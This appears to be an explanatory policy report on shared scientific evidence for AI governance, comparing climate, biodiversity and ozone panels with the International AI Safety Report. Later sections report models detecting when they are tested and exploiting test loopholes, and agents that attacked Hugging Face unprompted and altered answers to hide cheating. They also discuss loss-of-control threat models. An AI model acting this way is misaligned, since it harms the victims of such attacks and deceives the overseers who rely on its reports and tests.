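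Even if all of these mechanisms worked, governments might still disagree, because they differ in how much risk they accept before acting. In a simple model where a rule would completely prevent a harm, a government adopts the rule when the probability of the harm multiplied by its size is greater than the cost of the rule.

Suppose the harm would be 10 for both governments. The rule's burden on Government A is only 1, perhaps because A has no AI developers, so A acts when the probability of harm is above 1/10, or 10%. The burden on Government B is 4, so B acts only when the probability is above 4/10, or 40%.

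| Shared estimate of the probability | Expected harm | Government A (cost 1) | Government B (cost 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | Does not act | Does not act |
| 20% | 2 | Acts | Does not act |
| 50% | 5 | Acts | Acts |

Shared findings lead the two governments to the same policy only when the estimate they share is below both of their thresholds or above both. If it falls between the thresholds, here 10% and 40%, both governments can accept the estimate, reason correctly and still reach opposite decisions.

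Better evidence can even cause matching policies to diverge. Suppose A believes the probability is 20%, B believes it is 60%, and both adopt a rule. If a joint panel then persuades both that the probability is 30%, A would keep its rule and B would drop its own. That might be the right decision for B, given its costs.

Some serious estimates might well fall inside such a band. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that must choose between pausing completely and racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the example, fear of the rival gives the rule a greater downside, which raises the threshold.

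The rule's burden on B could shrink, though. If 3 of B's 4 points come from the fear that A will pull ahead while B obeys the rule, they disappear when both countries adopt the rule together. B's burden then falls to 1 point and its threshold to 10%, so the same 20% estimate justifies the rule for both countries. B would need to be confident that A was following the rule too. Bucknall and colleagues consider methods of verifying claims about AI systems one of the more suitable subjects for rivals to research together, because many of these methods would not make anyone's models more capable.

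### Disputes about values and interests

Critics can reply that most real disputes are about values, which shared findings can't settle. No experiment can show, for example, how much political stability is worth compared with free speech. Chatham House wrote in 2024 that states will never fully align on a single definition of AI safety, partly because their political values differ. It contrasted China's emphasis on sovereignty, social stability and national security with the rights-based approaches of Canada, the EU, Britain and the United States.

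Neither Chatham House nor Pouget and colleagues treat this as a reason to give up on common science. Governments can agree on how often a model gives usable instructions for an attack without sharing one definition of safety. If they agreed on that number, they would also see what they disagree about. If A and B both accept a measured rate of 20%, they can stop commissioning rival studies and look for a version of the rule that burdens B less.

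The objection still limits how much shared evidence can help. If B is defending an interest, the evidence helps only other countries, which can plan on the assumption that B won't act.

### Rivalry over what counts as a risk

Dong Ting of Tsinghua University objects more fundamentally that governments compete over the definition of risk. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) argues that American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of danger and essential partners in controlling it. Dong also argues that Europe's emphasis on ethics and trustworthy AI suits its experience as a regulator, and that China's description of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. On this view, a government gains power when others accept its list of dangers as the scientific consensus.

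Some evidence suggests that where experts live affects which dangers they put first. In May 2024, the UN advisory body polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries, and their answers varied by region. Overall, 78% were concerned or very concerned about damage to the information people rely on, but fewer than half felt that way about unintended actions by AI systems. The poll predates the agent incidents of 2026, so concern about unintended actions might be higher now. Even so, a report devoted to frontier models could be entirely accurate and still reflect the priorities of a few rich countries. UNCTAD warns that if developing countries are missing from AI governance, it may neglect matters such as the environmental damage from mining for AI hardware and the conditions of data workers.

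Pouget and colleagues want two separate assessments partly for this reason. Governments would help choose the subjects of a broad UN report, which could cover benefits as well as risks. Independent scientists would write a narrower annual report on the most advanced systems. This arrangement gives more governments a say in what is studied without letting them edit all the findings. It doesn't remove the politics, because somebody still has to decide which report gets more money and attention.

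Dong rejects a single framework for governing risk as neither achievable nor necessary, and prefers "competitive governance laboratories" that test how well different models of governance work. Judging between those models requires comparable results, so the proposal is closer to shared evidence than it first appears. Governments could refuse to rank AI risks together and still agree on how to count the cases in which an agent broke into someone else's computers.

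### Using shared knowledge to race

A finding that a model is dangerous often also shows that it is powerful. A government that learns that a rival's model can break into well-defended networks may respond by building a similar model.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models this problem as a race between two states to build a dangerous military technology. Each state divides its effort between speed and safety, and a disaster would hurt both. The state with better performance is more likely to win, with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−md</sup>), where d is its lead in performance and m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a lead affects the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.5, the leader wins about 62% of the time if m is 1, and over 99% of the time if m is 10.

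Revealing each side's capability can make the race safer or more dangerous. If the states learn that they are far apart, they compete less and can take more safety precautions. If they learn that they are close, they cut safety to get ahead. On average, public information makes the race safer than private information does, except when decisiveness is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein, who later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Better information about Germany's progress might have slowed that race.

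Behavioural evidence gives some support to the worry about close races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind whose risks built up over time, and falling behind drove them towards the unsafe choice. However, they were playing a stylised game rather than advising a government. *Racing to Ruin* suggests why a frightening report might fail to slow a race. In one version of its model, firms face danger even after they stop, and a higher level of danger makes them race for longer because they have less left to protect. Firms stop when further progress would make the danger grow sharply. A panel that wanted to discourage racing would therefore need to estimate how much the next step would increase the risk, as well as the current level of risk.

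*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds verified evidence of a hazard and decides whether to publish it. Defenders can use the warning to fix the problem, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up. In the model, the most advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have the most to lose if a rival speeds up. A shared record built from voluntary warnings would therefore tend to miss the projects that governments most need to know about.

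Ding's numerical illustration shows how much the design of the reporting system matters:

- With a moderate reward for public warnings, the rival speeds up after about 61% of them, but the overall risk of an accident still falls slightly, because defenders use the warnings.
- With a large reward, the rival always speeds up and the risk rises.
- If laboratories that receive the moderate reward can also report in confidence to a smaller group of defenders, the rival speeds up after only about 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in risk is more than six times as large.

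The model uses invented numbers and concerns two laboratories rather than two states, but it still suggests that governments should separate what defenders need from what competitors want. A panel could publish the hazard and the fix while keeping the method and the detailed test scores confidential. The United States did something similar in the early 1960s when, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

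*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that self-interest can favour a pause if uncontrolled superintelligence would be bad enough to outweigh the advantage of winning. Showing rivals the danger would then reduce racing. But governments would have to believe that the winner would also suffer, and that is much easier to believe about superintelligence than about a model that is only good at hacking.

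### Spreading a single error

Shared evidence can also lead every government to make the same mistake. If five governments investigate separately, each with a 20% chance of missing a real danger, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. If they all rely instead on one excellent panel that misses the danger only 5% of the time, each government is much less likely to be wrong, but the chance that all of them miss the danger rises to 1 in 20.

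The contrast is exaggerated, because governments already read the same papers and question the same companies, so their mistakes would overlap even without a shared panel. But it still shows why a shared assessment should add to national testing instead of replacing it. Pouget and colleagues advise the UN not to rely on the independent report alone for information on advanced AI, although their main concern is that governments left out of that report might reject the result. Two assessments are also a weaker check on each other if the same people write them, and Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

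Another safeguard is to combine many independent analyses, though this offers little protection if everyone has to approve the final wording. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes how the UN's climate panel synthesises separately developed models. Participants warned that the panel's need for consensus exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and they expected an AI panel to face similar pressure.

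Panels can instead publish their disagreements. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a leading machine-learning conference organise such reports and follow the climate panel's practice of describing alternative interpretations and recording dissent. It also notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, where governments most want a clear answer. If a panel reported that experts' estimates of a danger's probability ranged from 5% to 50%, Governments A and B could cite the same page to support opposite policies. The report would do little to help them agree, but a false consensus at 5% would lead both to ignore a danger that might be ten times as likely.

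## What do scientific panels on climate, ozone and other risks show?

Governments have shared evidence on other global risks for decades. Expert panels on climate and biodiversity have persuaded most governments to accept the same basic facts, but emissions have kept rising and species have kept disappearing. In contrast, expert panels on ozone helped governments tighten their rules on ozone-depleting chemicals several times, although that problem was unusually easy to solve.

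### How the IPCC writes a report

Two UN bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to review research on climate change. Its members are governments. They decide what each report will cover and approve its summary, and scientists do the writing in between. The rulebook of the IPCC (2013) has five main steps:

1. **Scope.** Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, who meet to draft an outline. Member governments then decide whether to commission the report and agree on its outline, schedule and budget.
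2. **Authors.** Governments and observer organisations propose names. The IPCC's elected Bureau chooses among them, and can add others, aiming for a range of views and regions.
3. **Expert review.** The authors assess the research, use set terms for how certain each finding is, and describe competing views that have serious scientific support. Outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment.
4. **Government review.** Governments and experts comment on a second draft for at least eight weeks.
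5. **Approval.** Governments send written comments on the summary for policymakers, then meet to approve it line by line.

Governments only "accept" the full report, which means they consider it balanced but haven't debated each line. The summary has to be consistent with the chapters, but the authors may edit the chapters after the meeting to match the summary, so some negotiated wording can end up in the scientific text.

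One round of assessment involved 782 authors, 66,000 papers and almost 200,000 review comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas*.

### Line-by-line approval

The approval session usually lasts a week. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* draws on her observation of IPCC meetings from 2014 to 2022. Delegates who dislike a sentence ask for a change, and the authors respond with wording they think the research supports. If a few delegations remain unhappy, they huddle with the authors at the back of the hall or in a corridor. If many do, the chair sends the dispute to a contact group led jointly by a delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak. If no wording satisfies everyone, governments can record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, or delete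 the sentence.

IPCC authors have some power too, because changing a sentence against their will would expose the panel to severe criticism. John Broome, a philosopher and one of the authors, recalled that delegates almost deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

Critics of the IPCC's approval process say policymakers end up writing the summaries meant to inform them. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016), Mach, Freeman and colleagues tested such complaints by comparing drafts of eight summaries with the final versions. Each grew by 17 to 53 percent during government review. The researchers also classified all 886 revisions to one summary. Its authors had made 598 of them before the approval session, mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. The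 288 made during the session put more weight on relevance to policy.

One of the four researchers, Chris Field, had served on the IPCC's Bureau, and deciding why someone changed a sentence takes judgement. The deletions are easier to check, and they look worse for the IPCC. Its 2014 summary on cutting emissions lost three figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income, and the section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Both subjects bore directly on the Paris Agreement negotiations, and De Pryck reports that several governments did not want these implications in the summary. Government approval therefore seems to do little harm to most of a summary, but it can remove the passages that matter most in a negotiation.

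Governments' objections don't always succeed. *Changing climate change* describes a 2013 dispute over the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide the world can emit before warming passes a given level. It reports that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, and that this was the last part of the summary to pass. The reference stayed in, and Mach and colleagues found that the text on cumulative emissions had grown from 145 words to 275.

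The effect on clarity is also mixed. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which one IPCC author co-wrote, suggests that repeated rounds of comment may cause authors to avoid clear statements. But Mach and colleagues found that four of the eight summaries became easier to read during government review, according to a standard measure based on sentence and word length. That measure can't detect vagueness, so both claims could be true.

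### What government approval buys

In return, governments find it harder to reject the science later. Delegates generally expect that nobody will reopen an approved statement in the UN climate negotiations, and campaigners have cited the summaries as evidence in court. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* (Andresen, Baral and colleagues, 2018) points out that President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol but accepted the science behind it. His dispute with other governments was then about whether to have mandatory limits on emissions.

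But a government can approve a text without believing it. In 2018 the first Trump administration approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, but asked for the minutes to note that it didn't endorse all the findings. At that year's climate summit the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a decision to "welcome" the report.

In February 2025 the United States missed an IPCC session for the first time, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). In January 2026 Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from both the IPCC and the biodiversity panel, according to IISD's *US Withdraws from 65 International Organizations, UN Agencies*. Taking part in approving a report gives a government a reason to accept its findings, but only as long as the government wants to take part.

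### Longer cycles and a stalled timetable

The IPCC takes much longer to complete an assessment cycle than it used to. The table shows the time from the first session of each cycle to the synthesis report that completes it, using dates from Carbon Brief's *Q&A*.

| Assessment | Start | Synthesis report | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 1988 | August 1990 | 1 year 9 months |
| Second | February 1992 | December 1995 | 3 years 10 months |
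| Third | September 1997 | September 2001 | 4 years |
| Fourth | April 2002 | November 2007 | 5 years 7 months |
| Fifth | April 2008 | November 2014 | 6 years 7 months |
| Sixth | October 2015 | March 2023 | 7 years 5 months |
| Seventh | July 2023 | Planned for 2029 | About 6 years |

The pandemic and a record number of reports explain part of the sixth cycle's length. Still, the IPCC finished its first assessment in under two years, so an intergovernmental panel doesn't have to take six or seven years. Andresen and colleagues think this quick first report may have contributed to the UN climate convention of 1992.

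Governments have now failed six times to agree on when the three main reports of the IPCC's seventh assessment should appear. Many countries want all three before November 2028, when governments finish a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want more time, arguing that poorer countries need it to publish research and review the drafts. According to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), governments had four options by October. The fastest would deliver the last report in September 2028 and the slowest in July 2029. Governments have argued for almost three years over this ten-month difference because it determines whether the reports can influence the review.

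De Pryck told Carbon Brief that some countries were clearly obstructing the work, but that some of their points about inclusion were legitimate. Inclusion was a problem at the February 2025 session, where the talks overran and many of the smallest delegations went home before the final decisions.

The IPCC decides by consensus, so a few objectors can block a decision. On 4 December 2026, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off talks on the timetable for the seventh assessment report (AR7) until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC announced that its work could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs its group on physical science, called the announcement "misleading" and said the conditions were very difficult.

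### The biodiversity panel

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) works much like the IPCC, with governments helping to set the scope of its reports and approving the summaries. But its assessments take about three years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Pouget and colleagues describe its approval as typically less detailed than the IPCC's, and note that it creates and dissolves working groups as needed, while the IPCC's are permanent. Governments can therefore take part in an assessment without it taking seven years.

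A faster panel, IPBES, has not stopped the loss of species. When Andresen and colleagues wrote in 2018, IPBES was too new to judge. But they found that even before it existed, scientists had practically no disagreement about how severe the loss was, and yet the loss had continued and grown worse. This is good evidence that scientific agreement is not enough, since governments mostly didn't act on it.

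### The ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Three panels advise its parties, covering atmospheric science, the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and technology and economics. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, traces the panels to Article 6 of the protocol, which requires the parties to review their controls at least every four years based on current evidence.

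When a panel reports, the parties to the ozone treaty already have a date on which they must consider whether their limits are right. They can then tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without negotiating a new treaty, and add other chemicals by amendment. The science panel reported in 1989, and the parties made cuts and adopted an amendment in 1990. It reported again in 1991, and they did the same in 1992. A United Nations handbook records both sets of changes. The IPCC's reports have no such link to binding limits, so its members can argue about whether a report should come before or after a climate review.

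UNEP's *Assessment Panels* credits the Montreal Protocol's assessment panels with helping governments reach "informed decisions" that made the protocol a success. UNEP started the panels, so it has an interest in judging them favorably. Andresen and colleagues have less of a stake and reach a similar view. They found that ozone was the only one of the global cases they compared in which decisions followed scientific advice.

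### Did the ozone panels cause agreement?

The ozone panels can't have caused the Montreal Protocol, because governments signed it in 1987 and formally established the panels in 1989. Earlier science certainly mattered. American scientists had warned about ozone depletion in 1974, and the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985 alarmed the public. But governments acted on a well-supported theory and the Antarctic measurements, before strong evidence emerged in 1988 that man-made gases were causing the observed thinning.

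The later tightening is harder to explain, because several things helped at once. Few companies made the chemicals. Substitutes were available, and Andresen and colleagues think this was perhaps the most important reason for success. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply and a fund to help them pay, and the United States pushed for strict rules. Any of these could have made agreement easier even without the panels.

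The substitutes and the panels are not entirely separate explanations, though, because part of the technology panel's work was to find out which alternatives worked and for which uses. A government willing to ban a coolant once refrigerator makers had a replacement still needed someone other than those makers to say whether they had one. The panels probably helped governments decide how far and how fast to cut, while the low cost of the substitutes explains why they were willing to cut at all. Nobody can test this directly, because there is no case without the panels to compare it with.

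Climate change is the most useful contrast with ozone. Its scientific panel, the IPCC, is at least as elaborate as the ozone panels, but replacing fossil fuels affects energy, trade and development in every country. Andresen and colleagues conclude that a scientific panel's design matters but is "seldom decisive".

### Genetically modified food and whaling

Governments shared a method for assessing the risks of genetically modified food but kept very different rules. In 2003 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international food-standards body whose members included the United States and all EU member states, adopted guidelines for testing the safety of food from genetically modified plants. Assessors compare the modified plant with its conventional counterpart and look for new toxins, possible allergens and changes in nutrition.

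American regulators decided in 1992 to treat most genetically modified foods like any others, and companies consulted them voluntarily before selling a new one. The EU required a scientific review, an official authorisation and a label for each product. The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case at the World Trade Organization, which found in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals and that several European countries had banned products without a proper risk assessment. The two systems remained different after the ruling. In 2015 the EU allowed its members to ban growing modified crops for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use, and more than half did so in all or part of their territory.

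The shared guidelines explained how to test a food, but they couldn't settle who should have to prove what before a food was sold, or whether shoppers were entitled to know how a company had bred its maize. The 2015 law at least made the disagreement more honest, because governments that opposed these crops for other reasons no longer had to claim that the crops were unsafe.

Because both systems had taken shape before the guidelines existed, the case mainly shows that common guidance didn't undo existing differences. The guidance might have done more if it had come first. Governments working on AI are closer to the position of 2003, because many already have rules.

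Whaling is a starker example of values prevailing over scientific advice. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission banned commercial whaling, although its scientific committee had recommended a more selective approach. Most members were deciding whether people should kill whales for profit at all, and estimates of how many whales remained could not settle that question. In this case values made governments stricter than their scientists advised, but they can also make governments more lenient, so shared evidence on AI will not necessarily lead to tighter rules.

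### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and other researchers compared environmental assessments in the 1990s and 2000s to find out why some influenced policy and others didn't. They found that potential users must see an assessment as relevant, credible and legitimate for it to influence policy. A relevant assessment addresses a decision that the user faces and arrives in time for it. A credible one seems likely to be true. A legitimate one comes from a process that the user considers fair, including to people like them.

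Each quality depends on who is judging. Andresen and colleagues write that rich countries tend to value the independence of science, whereas many developing countries see "autonomous" science as done by and for the rich North. These developing countries want governments to have a say at the end. A panel of eminent scientists from a few universities might therefore look highly credible in Berlin but illegitimate in Nairobi.

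Improving one quality can also damage another. If the IPCC publishes after the 2028 review, its reports will be less relevant, but if it hurries, Kenya can complain that its researchers had no time to contribute. Government approval makes a summary more legitimate, but the deletions governments made in 2014 made it less relevant to the negotiations at the time.

This research is more useful as a checklist than as a theory that predicts success. Researchers can easily infer that governments found a report legitimate from the fact that they acted on it, which would make the explanation circular. Biodiversity assessments were credible and widely accepted but still changed little, so even an assessment with all three qualities may fail if acting on it is expensive.

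### How AI differs

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, just as a handful made the chemicals that depleted the ozone layer. In this respect, AI is more like the ozone problem than climate change. But AI has no substitute that removes the danger and keeps the benefit. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, whereas a model that can't find software flaws is less useful to the people who fix them. Restricting a few producers may also not be enough, because others can run and modify open-weight models.

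**Access to evidence.** Much of the evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that make them, whereas scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission. The IPCC relies heavily on peer-reviewed research, but Pouget and colleagues point out that important AI research often appears outside peer review because the field moves so quickly, so an AI panel has to vet much of it itself.

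AI can change substantially during an IPCC-length assessment cycle, whereas the physical properties of carbon dioxide stay the same. If an AI panel had begun a six-year cycle in December 2020, governments would have agreed on its chapter headings two years before ChatGPT appeared, and the panel would be finishing its report now. The UN's AI panel reports every year, and governments do not approve the text.

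Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested keeping governments involved without requiring consensus. A council of 40 states could have changed the experts' wording only by a two-thirds majority, and any state that disagreed could have added a footnote. Under that rule, four objectors could not have held up a report. But the council could also have outvoted both the United States and China, the two governments whose acceptance matters most for frontier models.

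Climate scientists publish most of their data, and rivals can't use it as a weapon. But detailed results from hacking tests could help attackers and rivals, so some of the best evidence on AI will stay classified. A panel can't cite such evidence openly, and governments that have seen it may trust the panel less for leaving it out.

British scientists discovered the ozone hole because they had measured ozone from the same Antarctic station since the 1950s and could tell that the low readings of the early 1980s were abnormal. Climate scientists have temperature records that go back more than a century, and the IPCC publishes the methods that countries use to count their emissions. AI has no comparable measurements. Researchers replace a test once most models do well on it, so few scores from 2023 can be compared with scores from 2026. The IPCC already had long temperature records to draw on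 when it started, but an AI panel would have to help create the measurements it needs.

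## How does the International AI Safety Report work, and what has it found?

The International AI Safety Report is the closest AI equivalent to an IPCC assessment, but governments have much less power over its text. They nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but scientists write the report, and its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes the final decisions on its content. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026.

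### From Bletchley to the second edition

Britain, as host of the Bletchley summit, commissioned the report from Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award in computing. The UK government said that good practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired the report's guiding principles. In the interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanked 75 experts for producing it in about six months and conceded that it left out many important issues or covered them only briefly. The first full edition had 96 contributors and the second more than 100.

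A team of just over 30, led by Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, wrote the chapters of the second edition. Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior advisers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, to companies and civil society groups, and to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international bodies. The writers decided which comments to accept.

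The second edition lists panel nominees from 29 countries, plus the EU, the OECD and the UN. The commonly cited figure of more than 30 countries includes these organisations. Some nominees have been government officials and others academics, and Japan's was a senior executive at Sony.

Britain also provides the secretariat, which is based in its AI Security Institute and works with staff at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio advises. Britain agreed with the participating countries to keep this role until they choose a long-term international home (UK government, 2025).

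### Who decides the wording

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the principles and procedures for the first report. It gives Bengio the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the exact wording. He and the secretariat first try to bring the panel to agreement, and he decides if they fail. Panel members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

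A government that dislikes a sentence in the International AI Safety Report can record its dissent but can't block publication, whereas a few governments can at the IPCC. This makes the report much faster to publish. The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025 and came out about two months later. The drawback is that no government is committed to the findings.

Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, is the only panel member whose objections appear in the interim version. He found its tone "excessively negative" and feared that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did. He also wanted more on democracy, education and the information people rely on, and called the lack of attention to human-rights assessments a significant omission. Neither full edition has an appendix of differing views. The later drafts may have satisfied everyone, or nominees may have seen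 little point in printing objections that hadn't changed the report.

The rules also forbid policy recommendations. The report mostly complies by ending each chapter on a risk with a discussion of "challenges for policymakers", which sets out the trade-offs. But some passages do give advice, though few governments would object to it. The 2026 section on cyberattacks says policymakers "must therefore strike a careful balance" between restricting attack tools and helping defenders, and then lists what the balance should include. The interim version ended by invoking the precautionary principle to argue for spending more on understanding and addressing the risks.

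### The Key Updates of 2025

The first full edition was out of date before it was published. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then announced that its new model, o3, had beaten every earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. In a note at the front of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) told readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the chapters were written, and admitted that he had recently thought one of the results was out of reach.

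By October the project's leaders had begun supplementing the annual report with shorter Key Updates. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field moved too fast for a single yearly report. The first Key Update, a supplement to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. Bengio called it a bridge to the next full edition in a statement carried in AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

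The second update, also from 2025, was about risk management. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the update found that the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, but that the frameworks' effectiveness was uncertain.

No new edition or Key Update of the International AI Safety Report seems to have come out between February and early December 2026. Governments that relied on it alone would therefore have had no assessment of the year's most important incidents, such as Anthropic's warning about Mythos in April and the attack on Hugging Face in July. Part of the reason for the gap may be that Bengio now also co-chairs the UN panel, whose preliminary report came out on 1 July, as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) notes.

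### Three questions and three kinds of risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is organised around three questions:

1. What can general-purpose AI do today, and how might that change?
2. What emerging risks does it pose?
3. What ways of managing those risks exist, and how well do they work?

The International AI Safety Report expresses confidence that AI is improving, but not about how fast it will keep improving. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, yet still struggled to count the objects in a picture. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. That figure is now out of date, since by December 2026 the best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. For the period to 2030, the report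 uses four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to faster progress.

The risks fall into three categories, based on how the harm comes about. Misuse means using AI to do harm on purpose, as a fraudster does by cloning a voice. In a malfunction, the system does harm that nobody intended, such as giving a patient dangerous advice. Systemic risks, such as a fall in demand for junior writers, come from widespread use and can arise even if every system works properly. The categories can overlap. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did what a criminal might have done, but this was a malfunction because nobody had told them to do it.

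The AI report describes certainty in ordinary phrases such as "well-documented" and "remains uncertain" rather than in set terms like the IPCC's. This makes it harder to compare confidence between chapters. The table gives the main findings as of February 2026.

| Risk | Main finding | Confidence and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse:** fake content and crime | People use AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent | Many documented cases, but little data on how common they are |
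| **Misuse:** manipulation | In experiments, AI text can change beliefs as well as human writing does | Real cases exist but are not yet widespread |
| **Misuse:** cyberattacks | AI finds software flaws and writes malicious code, and real attackers use it | Investigators can rarely say how much AI contributed to an attack |
| **Misuse:** biological and chemical weapons | AI matches or beats experts on many tests of relevant knowledge | Very uncertain how far this raises the real danger |
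| **Malfunction:** unreliability | Many errors have become rarer, but no method makes AI reliable enough for critical uses | Strong evidence of harm from mistakes, less on agents |
| **Malfunction:** loss of control | Current systems show early signs of the necessary abilities, but not enough of them | Experts disagree widely about the future |
| **Systemic:** jobs | No effect yet on total employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations | Early evidence; economists disagree about what comes next |
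| **Systemic:** human autonomy | Relying on AI may weaken critical thinking and lead people to trust its answers too readily | Early evidence |

Under the third question, the most worrying finding for anyone who wants comparable tests is that tests before release don't reliably predict what a model will do in use. The International AI Safety Report calls this the evaluation gap. Models have also become better at detecting when they are being tested and at exploiting loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said that several such concerns "were only theoretical until this year".

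The International AI Safety Report finds that tricking models into giving harmful answers has become harder but is still possible, and that several layers of protection work better than one. Because some safeguards will fail, these layers include measures outside the model, such as stronger infrastructure.

### Loss of control before and after July 2026

The second edition defines loss of control strictly, as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems that can undermine human control, tend to use this ability harmfully, and have been deployed where they have the opportunity. Some experts think such an outcome could be as bad as human extinction, while others think it implausible. The report concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities to cause loss of control.

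The attack on Hugging Face happened five months later. In September, Bengio told the UN Security Council that "uncontrolled AI agents" had launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

The February finding that current systems could not cause loss of control arguably still holds, because OpenAI could stop its agents once it had found them. But the incident showed that agents can do damage outside their developer's systems long before they meet the report's definition of loss of control. A minister who had read only that finding might have been less prepared for July than one who had read the chapter on reliability, which warned that agents' failures can do more harm because people have fewer chances to step in. Bengio had also pointed to the rapid rise of autonomous agents at the New Delhi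 summit in February, when a moderator asked what had changed since the first edition, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

### Biological weapons in three editions

The assessment changed most visibly on whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers call such help "uplift" and usually measure it against what people can do with internet access alone.

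| Edition | Conclusion | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | No clear current threat; future threats hard to rule out | A few studies with mixed results, none of them on practical laboratory work |
| January 2025 | AI has some ability to give relevant instructions and solve problems, but real attempts still need substantial resources and expertise | New experiments in which a model sometimes planned better than experts with internet access; one company raised its own risk rating from low to medium |
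| February 2026 | AI can provide detailed help and matches or beats experts on many relevant tests, but the effect on real-world risk is very uncertain | Test scores, one trial that found substantial uplift, and several companies' decisions to add safeguards |

The level of concern rose with each edition, partly because the models improved and partly because researchers began testing them. In 2024, clear evidence was lacking mostly because few people had looked for it. Bengio's interim report did not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons because there was too little research.

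The newer evidence is stronger but still indirect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one model outperformed 94% of specialists on questions about troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, but building a weapon also requires equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. The trial that found substantial uplift used harmless stand-in tasks. Earlier trials had found little or no effect, but they were small, their participants may have been unrepresentative, and better models soon made them obsolete.

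The trial with the large effect also came from Anthropic, which was testing its own models. The company had the access and staff to run it, but outsiders had to take much of the result on trust. The direction of any bias is unclear, since a developer might want to look responsible or to avoid alarming regulators.

Several developers added extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a model would meaningfully help a novice. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but the safeguards don't prove that a model would give such help. OpenAI said that it lacked "definitive evidence" and was taking a precautionary approach.

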